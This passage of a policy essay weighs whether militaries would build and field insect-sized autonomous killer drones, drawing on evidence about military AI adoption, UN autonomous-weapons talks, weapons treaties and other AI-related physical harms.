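*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, treats inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them as separate stages, and predicts that the largest effects will take decades. By this reasoning, a superintelligence might design the drone in a week, but an army would still have to test it, buy it, train people to use it and decide what it is for.

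Armies are a difficult case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves have said that military AI has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis" (quoted in Sullivan 2026, *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*). Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that the usual checks on adoption are weak in an army. A hospital that adopts a bad system may face lawsuits, but taxpayers, soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of a bad weapon, and secrecy hides many of the failures. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon declares that "speed wins" and threatens to review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI.

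Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, is much less impressed by the Pentagon's speed. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight kinds, from technical problems and military culture to testing and oversight. He points out that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. He thinks a total war against a country like China would lower most barriers, but some technical and industrial problems would remain, and an army that waited for the war to start might be too late.

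The American air campaign against Iran offers some evidence for both of them. According to Steckler, AI raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 once Anthropic's Claude was part of the system. The military adopted AI very quickly, but it struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, roughly 340 a day, or 7% of what the software could handle. Commanders may not have wanted to strike more, but even then something other than AI limited the number of strikes. Steckler also says the strikes didn't bring strategic success.

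Older cases mostly support the view that militaries adopt drones slowly. According to War on the Rocks, the US Army's aviation branch spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to build its future around a limited drone called the Shadow, partly because its leaders didn't want to undermine the branch's pilot-centred culture. Britain and the United States had pilotless aircraft by 1918, but armies didn't use drones in large numbers until the Vietnam War, according to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*

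Russia's recent experience suggests the opposite. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the US Army War College, argues that wartime constraints drove continuous upgrades to Russian drones. Export versions shown in 2025 had twice the endurance of earlier ones.

The governments in *AI 2027* fall somewhere between these cases. They are racing and have waived many rules, but they aren't fighting each other. Russia and Ukraine improved their drones so fast partly because crews found out every day what had failed. Two armies at peace would have no such feedback on a completely new kind of weapon, however clever its designer. The evidence suggests that armies adopt new software quickly but new machines slowly, until a war makes them move faster. For weapons, this is a middle ground between *AI 2027* and the view of Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*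 that such a middle ground is hard to find.

Slow institutional change would also do little to stop a small group that already had a working drone. An intelligence service with a dozen drones, for example, could use them without a new training manual for the whole army.

### The UN talks and what they could achieve

Governments could also agree not to use such weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

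In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Fifty countries then asked for 25 days of formal negotiations in 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks*, 2026). By midway through a November conference in Geneva, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

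The conference didn't produce one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the text over the last two days. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the reported changes in wording are specific enough to be convincing. Delegates replaced a plan to negotiate a protocol with a plan for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 3:30 on Saturday morning, they changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia had reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also counts the United States and Israel among the opponents.

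The UN talks will continue until 2028 with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief still called the result a "significant achievement". Even if countries adopted a binding protocol at the end of 2028, it would probably come too late for the drones in the scenario. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force after adoption, and with the same delay a new protocol would take effect in 2031.

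Supporters could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as other countries did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests that they would have plenty of potential members. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either earlier treaty, and the scenario's drones belong to the United States and China.

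National policies are looser than they sound. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It required senior officials to review some systems but didn't require a person to approve each attack. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that, on the usual reading, a drone with a working off switch wouldn't count. The United States would mostly leave controls to individual governments. Any of them could drop those controls during an arms race, as the American commanders do in *AI 2027*.

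### Blinding lasers and poison

The ban on blinding lasers shows that the same convention can stop a weapon early. Countries adopted the ban in October 1995, when armies had developed lasers meant to blind soldiers permanently but had hardly used them. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale. The United States, Russia and China eventually joined, and no army has openly fielded such a weapon since.

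Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban than blinding lasers, which had limited military value. The laser ban also left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding other weapons. Autonomy is useful in almost every weapon, and an army can add or remove it with a software update that an inspector might never see. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a definition based on how the AI behaves. This would help lawyers specify what a ban covers, but inspectors would still need to find out what software a drone was running.

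The convention also hasn't produced a new law regulating weapons since 1995, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The nearest thing to an exception is a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

Insect-sized poison drones resemble blinding lasers more than autonomous weapons in general do, because they are a narrow type of weapon, no army depends on them yet, and many people would find them repugnant. They would also already be illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons, however they are delivered. The United States and China are both members, but *AI 2027* has both countries build the drones without mentioning the treaty.

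Governments could still field such drones despite the ban, just as Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention. But the ban would make it politically harder to field them openly, as two armies "bristling" with them would be doing. A government that wanted small drones could avoid the problem by using them only to scout.

### Why make a weapon so small?

An insect-sized drone would be worth choosing only if it offered something that cheap, ordinary-sized drones don't, and it would have serious disadvantages. Steckler notes that the best object-recognition models for computers small enough to carry on a drone perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. He thinks even the cheap drones common in Ukraine are too small for the best systems.

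The main advantage of a small drone is that people might not notice it. This matters most for spying, where an unnoticed drone can be useful without carrying a weapon or hurting anyone. It matters less on a battlefield, since soldiers in Ukraine often hear a drone coming and still can't escape it.

Secrecy could matter more in an assassination, which needs only one working machine. The attacker might pay almost any price for it. But if the machine broke and was left at the scene, it would be evidence, and if only two or three countries could build it, investigators would have very few suspects.

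Assassins also have simpler methods. Governments have long killed opponents with guns, bombs and poison, and attackers have already tried ordinary drones. Drones exploded near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at a parade in 2018, and others struck the home of Iraq's prime minister in 2021. Both men survived. These attacks suggest that drones appeal to assassins, but they don't suggest that the lack of smaller drones was holding assassins back.

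Secrecy also fits poorly with the rest of the story. A country that wants to deter a rival has to let the rival know about its weapons, and *AI 2027* describes two governments that openly race and then bargain over disarmament. A few secret drones in an intelligence service could still kill someone important, but they wouldn't match that description and would fall far short of the thousand in the draft question.

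### Other ways AI could cause physical harm

The International AI Safety Report, the most thorough official review of AI risks, has little bearing on tiny drones. Its second edition, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Drones mostly use narrow software to find their targets, so their absence from the report doesn't mean the danger is small. The physical harms that the report discusses at length come mainly from biological and chemical weapons and from cyberattacks.

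On biological weapons, the experts note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They find it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold people back. They say criminals and governments already use AI for cyberattacks, but it isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about a similar question. AI models have improved a great deal since February.

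| Source of harm | Record so far | What could make it much worse | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-sized drones | Most strikes in the war in Ukraine, nearly all with a person choosing the target | Cheap target-recognition software | Jamming, weather, interceptors |
| AI that picks targets for ordinary bombs | Used in Gaza and Iran | Far longer target lists | Aircraft, munitions, commanders' decisions |
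| Hacking of power, water or hospitals | Blackouts lasting hours, few known deaths | AI that finds and exploits flaws unaided | Repairs, manual controls, better software |
| Biological attack | No publicly known mass attack with AI's help | Spread from person to person | Materials, laboratory skill, public health |
| Insect-sized killer drones | None | Mass production of a working design | Power, wind, range, sensing |

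Biological attack is the clearest case of a harm that could grow without further manufacturing. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people by official counts, spreading from person to person. A drone swarm can harm only as many people as its working machines can reach. So someone who thought the drones more likely than an engineered pandemic could still reasonably worry more about the pandemic.

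Attacks on infrastructure can also reach many people at once, but they usually harm each person less. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. A longer failure in winter, or one that hit hospitals, could be much deadlier.

Armies already use AI to choose targets in large wars, though this gets less attention than killer robots. Sullivan writes that AI helped Israel's army go from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, or about 700 times as many. The laws of war require armies to weigh the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. An army that finds many more lawful targets can therefore kill many more civilians without breaking that rule, even if the software makes no mistakes. Nobody outside the army knows how accurate the software was. The army attacked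 the targets it suggested mostly with ordinary bombs and missiles, which armies had in quantity long before anyone forecast insect-sized drones for 2029.
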